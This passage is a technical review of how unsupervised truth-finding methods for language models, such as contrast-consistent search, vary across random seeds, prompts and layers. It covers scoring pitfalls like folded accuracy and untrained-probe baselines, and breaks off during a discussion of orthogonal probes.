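# Seed variance and run-to-run instability of unsupervised truth-finding methods

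## How truth is searched for without labels

Unsupervised truth-finding methods use a language model to sort statements into true and false without being given any correct answers. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and through training it develops internal representations of many properties of text, apparently including whether a statement is true. Most of the methods search these representations for that property. A newer family of methods has the model label a dataset and keeps the labels that fit together. Both involve random choices, so two runs of the same method on the same model can give different results. One run may find truth, while another finds some other feature of the text or nothing useful. Researchers want to use these methods on questions that have no answer key, so it matters a good deal whether anyone can notice this without one.

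Developers usually train language models to imitate human text or to produce answers that people rate highly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that imitation can reproduce common misconceptions, and that ratings can reward errors the raters fail to catch. Correct labels would solve this problem, but Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that good human labels become difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman abilities. One alternative, easy-to-hard generalisation, is to train a model on easy questions that people can label, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compare this with "unsupervised elicitation",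 their term for methods that use no labels.

A more conceptual reason to avoid human labels is that they record what people believe, so a classifier fitted to them may pick up human belief where it differs from whatever the model represents as true. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) criticize the existing methods but accept this motivation, because nobody has a ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

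### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined two models, UnifiedQA, where the list has 1,024 entries, and GPT-J, where it has 4,096. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a truth direction is a direction in that space along which true and false statements separate. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, take the existence of such directions as established but dispute how universal they are.

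A probe is a small classifier fitted to activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. Fitting a probe is routine with labels, but without them a method needs another way to separate truth from the many other properties that activations encode. Most methods use contrast pairs for this.

A researcher who does not know whether cats are mammals can still write two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and be certain that exactly one is true. These texts form a contrast pair, written $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for question number $i$. Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Some researchers use statements instead of questions. *Polarity-aware* variants of the method, as in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*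 (2025), start from sentences like "Cats are mammals", while Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, give the example of "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". The researcher runs both texts through the model and saves one activation from each, usually that of the last token at a chosen layer. These activations are written $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

The two cat activations differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. The first difference is of no interest, but it is probably the larger of the two, so the next step, normalisation, tries to remove it:

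$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts in the dataset, and $\mu^-$ is the mean of all the "No" texts. Subtracting each mean from the activations in its group removes what the texts in that group have in common and leaves what is particular to cats. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, though they consider this less essential.

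Normalisation depends on a dataset in which "Yes" is correct for some questions and "No" for others. If "Yes" were correct for every question, every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting the mean would remove the average effect of truth along with that of the word. Canavan and colleagues therefore describe contrast-consistent search as a method designed for balanced training sets, and point out that nobody can check the balance without labels.

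### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, fits a linear probe to the normalised activations. The probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The language model itself stays as it was; only $\theta$ and $b$ change during fitting. Since there are no labels to compare the outputs with, CCS relies on a property that the probabilities ought to have. A question with a clear answer cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its answer, so the two probabilities in a pair should sum to one. The consistency loss penalises departures from this:

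$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would do better still, with a loss of exactly zero, and it would do so for every question while answering none. To rule this out, CCS adds a confidence loss:

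$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for the illustrative probe and 0.25 for the one stuck at 0.5. This loss is not enough alone either, because a probe that gave 0 to every text would reduce it to zero. CCS therefore minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the pairs.

The original confidence loss has a quirk. It rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1, which biases the probe downwards. The effect is easiest to see in a probe that has to give the same number to everything. Roger calculates that the best such constant is 0.4, with a total loss of 0.2, although nothing about the task favours 0.4 over 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this with a symmetric form, which Schouten and Bloem also use:

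$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1 - p(x_i^+),\, 1 - p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

Constants of 0.4 and 0.6 now give the same loss. For the cat pair, the smallest of the four numbers is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so the symmetric confidence loss is 0.01 and the total loss is 0.02.

Once the probe is fitted, each pair offers two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes": $p(x_i^+)$ directly, and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ by way of the "No" text. The loss only encourages them to agree, so CCS takes their average:

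$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]$$

For cats this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85$. That is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". The same probe can be applied to new questions.

### Clustering, and searching for labels directly

Contrast pairs can also be used without probabilities, by subtracting the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation. The result is a true text minus a false one for "Are cats mammals?" and a false text minus a true one for "Is 22+59=237?", another example from Burns and colleagues. If the two halves of each pair still differ mainly in truth, the results for these two questions should point in roughly opposite directions, and the full set of results should fall into two groups.

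CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component) uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. It then assigns each question to one of two groups according to whether its difference falls above or below zero on that direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses a closely related method, deriving a truth axis from the dominant direction of the differences between true and false minimal pairs.

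Farquhar and colleagues apply two-cluster k-means to the same differences. This method looks for two centres instead of one direction. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each difference to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues' method, searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that break no stated logical rule, such as the rule that two different answers to a sum cannot both be correct. It belongs to a different family of methods because it does not fit a probe or use activations.

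### What a run can end on

A run is one execution of a method with a fixed seed, prompt, layer and data. The seed is the number that determines the random choices. A run is meant to find truth, meaning that the two groups it produces match the true and false answers. A probe can do this only if the activations contain a usable truth direction. Burns and colleagues note that the model must be able to evaluate the statement and must actually do so while processing the text, and that it is unclear when these conditions hold.

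A run can also end on a distractor, a feature other than truth that satisfies the objective as well or better. For example, if each question came with the opinion of a character who is right half the time, a probe that tracked that opinion could be as confident as one that tracked truth, and its probabilities for the two answers could sum to one just as closely. The CCS loss would not penalize this probe, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions.

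The remaining possibility is a degenerate solution, which does well on all or part of the objective but carries no information, like the probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem show that a probe without a constant term can end up this way either because its weights shrink to zero or because they point in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Such directions always exist when the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts. In ICM, the corresponding failure is to give every example the same label, which makes each label very easy to predict from the rest. Degenerate solutions like these are easy to recognise from the output, but a distractor is harder to detect because it divides the data confidently into two groups, as truth would.

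A run that separates true statements from false ones still does not establish which group is the true one. Reversing the sign of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1 - p$. The cat pair goes from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged answer drops from 0.85 to 0.15, but the symmetric loss stays at 0.02. (The original loss can change a little when a pair does not sum to one, but only because of its downward bias.) A probe that is wrong about everything can therefore achieve the same loss as one that is right about everything. The clustering methods have the same ambiguity, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and k-means clusters come unnamed. Researchers usually resolve it with labels. Burns and colleagues take whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy on the test set, and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026)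 settles the sign at each layer by a majority rule over labelled examples. Burns and colleagues also describe a method that in principle needs no labels, which is to join two statements from opposite groups with "and". The compound must be false, so the group it falls into is the false one, provided that the model can handle conjunctions.

### Where runs can differ

Some of the differences between runs come from the seed. CCS improves its probe by gradient descent, a series of small adjustments that reduce the loss. Burns and colleagues start from a random vector of length one, while Farquhar and colleagues draw each starting weight from a truncated normal distribution and repeat the fit with 50 seeds, changing nothing else. K-means needs random starting centres. CRC-TPC has no starting weights, although some software for its principal component analysis uses random numbers internally. In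 ICM, chance determines which examples receive the first, random labels, which example comes up next, and whether the search keeps a new label that lowers the score.

The data sample is another source of variation. For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues draw 1,000 examples at random and fit the probe on 60 per cent of them. A different draw changes the pairs used to fit the probe and the two means that normalisation subtracts.

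Other differences come from decisions that the researcher makes, often without much to go on:

- The prompt, meaning the wording around the question and the answer. Burns and colleagues use between 8 and 13 templates for each dataset, and Farquhar and colleagues use one in their main experiments.
- The token whose activation is saved. It is often the answer word itself, but Schouten and Bloem also fit probes to the full stop that follows it.
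- The layer. Burns and colleagues take the last one by default, Farquhar and colleagues take layer 30 of 80 in the model Chinchilla, and Schouten and Bloem take layer 16 in Llama-2-7b. Canavan and colleagues use the layer at which CCS performed best on an unmodified set of mathematics problems, which is something one can only find out with labels.

A reported spread "across runs" may reflect different sources of variation. Training fifty probes on the same activations, with only the starting weights changed, tests how much the optimiser's result depends on initialisation, while using nine prompts tests how much the result depends on wording. A method can vary little on one of these tests and a lot on the other.

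## How runs are scored and how often they succeed

Researchers usually score a run by its accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret for an unsupervised method because someone has to decide which of the two groups counts as "true", and an untrained probe can score well above 50%. Finding out how often a method succeeds also takes many runs, and a mean with an error bar can describe those runs poorly.

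### Folded accuracy

Since CCS cannot tell which of its two groups is the true one, Burns and colleagues report the higher of the two possible accuracies. This is the folded accuracy:

$$a_{\text{folded}} = \max(a,\, 1-a) = 0.5 + |a - 0.5|$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy before folding, so a probe that answers 30% of the questions correctly scores 70%. Farquhar and colleagues call folding "truth-disambiguation". Canavan and colleagues fold the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

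Folding uses the test labels to decide which side of the probe is true, which is one bit of information. For a good probe, a few labels are enough to find this bit. If a probe separates the groups with 95% accuracy, a majority vote over three labelled questions finds the right sign about 99% of the time. For a probe with 55% accuracy, the same vote is right only 57% of the time, so folding gives weak probes the right sign when their users would struggle to find it.

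Folding also raises scores that are due to chance. Most of the test sets that Burns and colleagues use have 400 questions. Random guesses on 400 yes-or-no questions would average 50% before folding and about 52% after. With 100 questions, the folded average would be 54%.

The score also depends on which questions are used to choose the sign. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes would copy a character who deliberately misclassifies texts about companies, and they chose the sign using only the other texts. If they had instead picked the sign that gave the higher accuracy on the company texts, a probe that got all of those texts wrong would have scored 100% on them.

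### The score of an untrained probe

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger measured the accuracy of CCS probes with random starting weights and no training. The experiments used 10 seeds, two models (UnifiedQA and GPT-J), and only datasets on which a supervised probe, one fitted with labels, reached at least 90%. On some of these datasets, the untrained probes averaged about 75%, where guessing would score 50%. CCS did better, but Roger concluded that future work should compare its results with untrained probes rather than with 50%.

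This result depends on folding. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so the accuracies of untrained probes average 50% before folding. A folded average of 75% means the probes were, on average, 25 points above or below 50%.

A short calculation shows how salient truth has to be for this to happen. A linear probe sorts the questions by the sign of $\theta^\top d_i$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two normalised activations for question $i$. Suppose that truth accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in these differences, and that the rest is Gaussian noise spread thinly over many directions. The average folded accuracy of a random probe is then

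$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

This gives 53% when truth accounts for 1% of the variance, 60% when it accounts for 10%, and 75% when it accounts for half. Real activations are more complicated, but the calculation suggests that untrained probes do well mainly where truth accounts for a large share of the variance.

Burns made a similar point in a comment on Roger's post. Burns found the result unsurprising for UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, and for the easiest datasets, but doubted it would hold for most models and datasets. Burns also disputed that the gap was small, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five. Burns and Roger agreed that the baseline was worth using.

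On at least one other task, random directions perform at chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether they could separate the prompts of a test benchmark from ordinary chat messages, using 10 seeds at every layer of six models. The AUROC stayed near 0.5. Symmetry alone would produce an average of 0.5, but the scores also lay in a narrow band around it, so folding would have changed little. The floor therefore varies, and researchers have to measure it for each model and dataset. Farquhar et al. and Canavan et al. both include a random probe in their comparisons.

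Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a ceiling as well as a floor. Garg's floor is what a few simple inputs already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The same arithmetic works with an untrained probe as the floor and a supervised probe as the ceiling:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose CCS scores 80% and a supervised probe scores 95%. If the floor is 50%, CCS has covered two thirds of the distance from the floor to the probe's score. If the floor is 75%, it has covered a quarter.

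### What an error bar measures

Burns and colleagues report the average accuracy of CCS as 71.2(3.2), where the number in parentheses measures variation across prompts. For each model and dataset, they computed the standard deviation of accuracy over the prompt wordings, then averaged these standard deviations over the datasets. By default they fit one probe to all of a dataset's prompts together, so the number describes how much a single probe's accuracy changes with the wording of the test questions. It captures very little of the variation across seeds, because they had already fitted each probe 10 times and kept one of the results.

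Neither a spread across prompts nor one across seeds covers the uncertainty that comes from the test sample. If a probe's true accuracy is $a$ and the test set has $m$ questions, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

For an accuracy of 80% on 400 questions, the standard error is 2 points. The test sets of Wen and colleagues have between 933 and 2,971 examples, so at the same accuracy the standard error is between 1.3 and 0.7 points. Running more seeds does not reduce this uncertainty, because every seed is evaluated on the same questions. If fifty seeds all produced the same direction, the standard deviation across seeds would be zero, but with 400 test questions the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy would still extend about 4 points either way.

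Reporting a single seed leaves out the variation between seeds, which can mislead even with supervised probes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) takes its main results from one seed and compares that seed with the average of five. On data like the training data, the single seed scored 0.63 and the average was 0.62 on the paper's scale (which is not accuracy). On a different task, the single seed scored 0.35 and the average was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The overall pattern of decline was the same across seeds, but the single seed understated the average decline.

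### Distributions with two peaks

Suppose a researcher runs a method with ten seeds. Five runs score 95% and five score a useless 50%. The mean is 72.5% and the standard deviation is 22.5 points, but no run scores near the mean. The mean alone would suggest a consistently mediocre method, which would need a better objective or better data, whereas users of this method mainly need a way to recognise the good runs.

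In this example, the large standard deviation suggests that the runs split into high and low scores. Folded accuracies lie between 50% and 100%, so with a mean of 72.5% their standard deviation cannot exceed 24.9 points. A value close to that limit means that most runs lie near one end or the other. Averaging each seed's scores over datasets first hides this split. Suppose that on each of ten datasets a seed has an even and independent chance of scoring 95% or 50%. The seeds' averages would then cluster around 72.5% in a single peak, with a standard deviation of only 7 points.

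In ordinary supervised training, the labels give every run the same target, and a mean and standard deviation usually describe the runs well. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports training an image classifier with 500 seeds, and the final accuracies formed one fairly narrow peak. CCS has no labels to set a common target, and Farquhar and colleagues observed two-peaked distributions among CCS runs that differed only in their starting weights.

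When the runs split almost evenly between two peaks, a single run can move the median from one peak to the other. Schouten and Bloem report the mean and standard deviation of their CCS runs in one table and the minimum, median and maximum in another. The minimum shows whether any run failed badly, but not how many did.

It is better to plot every run, as Farquhar and colleagues do, or to report the hit rate, the share of runs above a stated accuracy. The hit rate in the invented example is 50% for any threshold between the two peaks. A sensible threshold also lies clearly above the score of untrained probes and below that of a supervised probe. Where untrained probes average 75%, a threshold of 70% would count many of them as hits. If the scores have no gap, the hit rate depends heavily on the threshold, so the full distribution is needed.

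### How many runs a claim needs

A hit rate is itself an estimate. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of all possible runs fail, and that the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $f$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no run has failed:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The table applies this to run counts that researchers in this field have used. The last column gives the chance that a method with a 20% failure rate would show no failures.

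| Runs | Used by | Upper bound on the failure rate if no run fails | Chance of seeing no failure if 20% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wen and colleagues | 63% | 51% |
| 10 | Roger | 26% | 11% |
| 30 | Schouten and Bloem | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 50 | Farquhar and colleagues | 5.8% | 0.001% |

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a method that fails more often than it works. When none of a larger number of runs fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, and it takes 299 such runs to bring it below 1%. The estimate is also imprecise when some runs fail. Five successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the success rate, and 25 in 50 give 36% to 64%.

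The number of runs differs partly because the methods need different amounts of compute. Fitting a linear probe to saved activations is fast, so running hundreds of seeds is practical. ICM has to query the language model for each label it considers, so every extra run takes a lot of compute.

The bound covers only what the researcher varied, so fifty successful seeds with one prompt count as a single trial when testing prompts. CRC-TPC should give nearly the same answer for all fifty seeds on the same activations, and that agreement is not evidence about what another sample of questions would produce.

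### All runs or a selected one

Burns and colleagues fit each CCS probe 10 times and report the run with the lowest loss, which shows how well the whole procedure works, including the selection. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 of their runs because they are interested in how robust the methods are. Their results show how often a single attempt works.

The selected run alone is not enough to work out the hit rate. If half of all runs succeed, at least one of ten will succeed 99.9% of the time, and if only 10% succeed, the chance is still 65%. How often the selected run succeeds also depends on the selection rule, which could do anything from finding a successful run whenever one exists to doing no better than picking at random. Burns and colleagues' rule uses no labels, so someone without an answer key could use it. Each selected result counts as one trial of the procedure, however many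 runs it was selected from.

Selection with test labels, by contrast, produces a score that a user could not count on. If the invented method again has an even chance of scoring 95% or 50%, independently at each layer, a researcher who tries five layers and reports the best will report 95% about 97 times in 100. A user who has no labels and must pick one layer has only an even chance of getting 95%.

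The inflation occurs even when there is nothing to find. Wen and colleagues compare ICM with CCS, and for CCS they report the highest accuracy over all layers and both signs. On Alpaca, a dataset about which of two responses is better, this was 53% on 933 test examples. The best folded score from ten independent sets of random guesses would also average about 53%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the comparison is rough, but the result gives little reason to think that CCS found anything on Alpaca. The selection favours CCS, so it makes ICM's reported advantage look smaller.

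Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the layer in advance, choosing it on separate labelled data, or reporting every layer. They can also choose it without labels, as Burns and colleagues did for models with both an encoder and a decoder. They used the activations from whichever part generally gave the lower CCS loss.

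## Accuracy and direction across random starting weights

On some datasets, CCS runs that differ only in their starting weights all reach almost the same accuracy, while on others some runs find truth and others do no better than chance. Runs with the same accuracy can also find quite different directions, and researchers disagree about whether that matters.

### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem fitted CCS probes to layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, with 30 seeds for each of nine datasets. They did this separately for the activations of the answer word and of the full stop that follows it. Three of the datasets contain simple statements: comparisons, translations from Spanish to English (sp_en_trans) and the countries that cities lie in. Amazon and imdb contain reviews to classify as positive or negative. The other four require some reasoning about whether one statement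 follows from another (ent_bank, snli and rte) or about cause and effect (copa). The table combines two of their tables and gives accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Answer word: mean ± SD | Answer word: min / median / max | Full stop: mean ± SD | Full stop: min / median / max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 ± 0 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 ± 1 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
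| cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 ± 0 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 ± 0 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
| imdb | 87 ± 0 | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 ± 7 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| ent_bank | 79 ± 10 | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 ± 16 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| snli | 71 ± 14 | 49 / 86 / 90 | 85 ± 6 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| copa | 59 ± 6 | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 ± 2 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| rte | 54 ± 6 | 46 / 50 / 61 | 54 ± 7 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

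On comparisons, cities and amazon, the seed makes almost no difference. On ent_bank at the full stop, about half the runs score 93% or more, but the worst scores 48%. On snli at the answer word, the median run scores 86% and the worst 49%. Other seeds reached 90% or more on the same activations, so a lack of knowledge in the model cannot explain these failures. On copa and rte, by contrast, the median runs are close to chance, and the best of 30 seeds reaches only 68%.

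Some of the minimum accuracies are below 50%, so Schouten and Bloem cannot have chosen each probe's sign by its accuracy on the test questions, which would have turned 48% into 52%. They may have used the training questions instead.

The two sets of figures do not fully agree. For ent_bank at the answer word, the mean is 79%, although the lowest of the 30 accuracies is reported as 84%. For imdb at the full stop, the standard deviation is 7 points, although all the runs lie between 87% and 89%, which allows a standard deviation of 1.5 at most. For snli at the answer word, the mean and median differ by 15 points, which is barely possible given the reported standard deviation, since a mean and a median can never differ by more than one standard deviation. The paper does not explain these discrepancies. The tables may come from separate batches of runs, but in that case some setting probably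 changed too, because chance is unlikely to remove every low-scoring run from a second batch of 30. It is safest to leave ent_bank at the answer word out of any argument about seeds. Both tables show large differences between seeds for snli at the answer word and for ent_bank at the full stop.

### What each part of the loss contributes

To test whether the two-part loss was responsible, Schouten and Bloem removed one part at a time on the five datasets where CCS had performed well.

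If the confidence loss only ruled out the degenerate probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, one could drop it and rule out that probe by other means. Schouten and Bloem tried forcing the weight vector to have length one and removing the null space, the directions along which the training activations do not vary. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation, in per cent, for each version of the loss.

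| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency, unit length | Consistency, null space removed | Consistency, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 62 ± 9 | 65 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 66 ± 12 | 65 ± 14 | 74 ± 14 |
| cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 72 ± 13 | 77 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 |
| amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 65 ± 11 | 72 ± 13 | 64 ± 9 |
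| imdb | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 61 ± 7 | 63 ± 9 | 58 ± 7 |

Dropping the confidence loss cuts average accuracy over the five datasets from 96% to 65%. With both changes, the average without the confidence loss is still only 64%. Full CCS with both changes stays within a point of ordinary CCS on every dataset, so the changes themselves are not harmful. Dropping the consistency loss instead of the confidence loss lowers the average by only about two points.

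An untrained probe may also reach 65% accuracy, since Roger's untrained probes exceeded that on some easy datasets, though with other models.

The two changes fail because they exclude only directions with exactly zero variance. Activations vary slightly along many of the remaining directions, and these satisfy the consistency loss almost as easily. Suppose a unit-length probe points along one of them, and $\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}$ is 0.01 for both texts in a pair. Both outputs are then 0.5025, and the consistency loss is $(1.005 - 1)^2 = 0.000025$. Suppose another probe points along a truth direction, and $\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}$ is 2 for the true text and −1.8 for the false one. Its outputs are 0.88 and 0.14, and its consistency loss is about 0.0005, roughly twenty times that of the useless probe. The symmetric confidence loss is lower for the informative probe, at about 0.014 compared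 with 0.25 for the useless one.

Activations in Llama-2-7b have 4,096 entries, so a run can end on any of many low-variance directions. This would explain why the consistency-only probes vary so much from seed to seed.

The confidence loss has the opposite effect. If the weight vector has a fixed length, the outputs can come close to 0 or 1 only when the activations lie far from zero along the probe's direction, which means that they vary a lot along it. Schouten and Bloem tested this by measuring how much of each weight vector lies in the space spanned by the top $K$ principal components of the activations:

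$$\lambda^K(\theta) = \frac{\lVert V_{:K}\,\theta \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

Here $V_{:K}$ holds the first $K$ principal components, which are the directions of highest variance. The measure is 0 for a vector orthogonal to all of them and 1 for a vector in their span. On imdb, the average over 30 seeds was close to 0 for the consistency-only probes, and adding the confidence loss increased it. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component.

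High variance helps because researchers construct the two halves of a contrast pair to differ mainly in the feature of interest, so that feature often accounts for much of the variance, especially at the answer word. Where truth is less prominent, the confidence loss still pulls the probe towards whatever varies most. The consistency loss then helps choose among the high-variance directions. Removing the consistency loss raises the standard deviation across seeds from 0 to 8 points on sp_en_trans and from 0 to 9 on imdb.

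Schouten and Bloem did not run these experiments on snli or ent_bank, so the link to the failures there is indirect. Their analysis of the loss as an eigenvalue problem, which the next section covers, suggests that the halves of a pair in the less stable datasets differ in more than one way. If so, several directions may give about equally low loss, and the starting weights may determine which one a run reaches.

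### Whether accurate seeds find the same direction

The standard measure of how closely two probes align is the cosine similarity of their weight vectors:

$$\cos(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \frac{\theta_1^\top \theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Opposite CCS probes divide the questions into the same two groups, so only the absolute value matters here.

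Roger trained 10 CCS probes with different seeds on each dataset separately and compared their directions in pairs. Roger concluded that CCS always found roughly the same direction, at least where it was accurate, which was on UnifiedQA and, for GPT-J, on imdb. The post describes a cosine of 0.4 as already quite big in spaces of this size. It is big compared with chance, because the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 for UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for GPT-J's 4,096. A cosine of 0.4 is at least 12 standard deviations from zero, so the directions found from different seeds clearly have something in common. But it also corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so they can still differ a lot.

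In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine similarity between CCS probes on five datasets, using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, UnifiedQA's decoder, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The average was 0.78, ranging from 0.53 for GPT-Neo to 0.88 for UnifiedQA's decoder. Random probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 with the CCS probes.

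Their detailed results support Roger's qualification about accuracy. CCS scored above 90% in seven of the twenty combinations of dataset and activations, and in those seven the cosine between CCS probes averaged between 0.84 and 0.99. However, a stable direction is not always accurate. The table gives six of the twenty combinations.

| Activations and dataset | Cosine between CCS probes | CCS accuracy (%) | Untrained probes (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
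|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA decoder, IMDB | 0.99 | 92.8 | 71.9 | 92.0 |
| DeBERTa, Amazon | 0.95 | 94.8 | 81.5 | 95.0 |
| UnifiedQA encoder, RTE | 0.97 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 70.5 |
| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ | 0.81 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 0.70 | 50.0 | 65.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-Neo, Amazon | 0.30 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 88.0 |

Accuracy can be low whether or not different seeds produce similar directions. On RTE with UnifiedQA's encoder, the directions are almost identical across seeds but barely predict truth, while on Amazon with GPT-Neo, accuracy is low and the directions are scattered. In the last four rows, probes trained with the CCS loss were less accurate than the average untrained probe, although a supervised probe shows that the activations contained usable information.

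Fry and colleagues also looked at what CCS is effectively optimising. They point out that the probe classifies only the difference between the two halves of a pair, so it never has to separate the true texts from the false ones with a single boundary. They then proposed a simpler loss for a weight vector of length one:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = \lambda\,\sigma_m^2 - (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_d^2$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the average squared difference between the two halves of a pair along the probe's direction, and $\sigma_m^2$ is the average square of their sum. A large difference keeps the halves apart, and a small sum keeps them at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

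The $\lambda$ that best matched CCS was 0.9 or higher in every case, and the resulting probes had an average cosine of 0.63 with CCS probes. The $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on labelled training data was often close to 0, which makes the method almost the same as CRC-TPC. On BoolQ with UnifiedQA's encoder, accuracy was 52% at the CCS-like setting of 0.975 and 78% at 0. CCS therefore probably fails on this dataset because of the balance built into its objective, and rerunning it with new seeds would not help much.

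This fits with what Schouten and Bloem found. The confidence loss draws the probe towards high-variance directions, but on some datasets the pull may be too weak to bring it to the one that encodes truth.

### Twenty orthogonal probes

Even when the seeds agree on an accurate direction, other directions may be accurate too. Roger tested this with recursive CCS, an idea credited to Nora Belrose. It trains a series of probes, each with a direction at right angles to those of all the earlier probes. When each probe was trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where accuracy went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

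Roger took this to mean that there are many truth-like features and that CCS finds only one of them. Weighted sums of the 20 probes are often accurate too. If a sum can include or leave out each probe, there are $2^{20}$ possible sums, or about a million, so identifying the one that matches the model's beliefs would require at least 20 bits of information. Burns and colleagues had hoped that a few bits would be enough.

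Another of Roger's experiments seems to point the other way. Using labels, Roger computed the difference between the mean activations of true and false texts, scaled it to a unit vector $\Delta$, and removed that direction from every activation:

$$\hat{x} = x - (\Delta^\top x)\,\Delta$$

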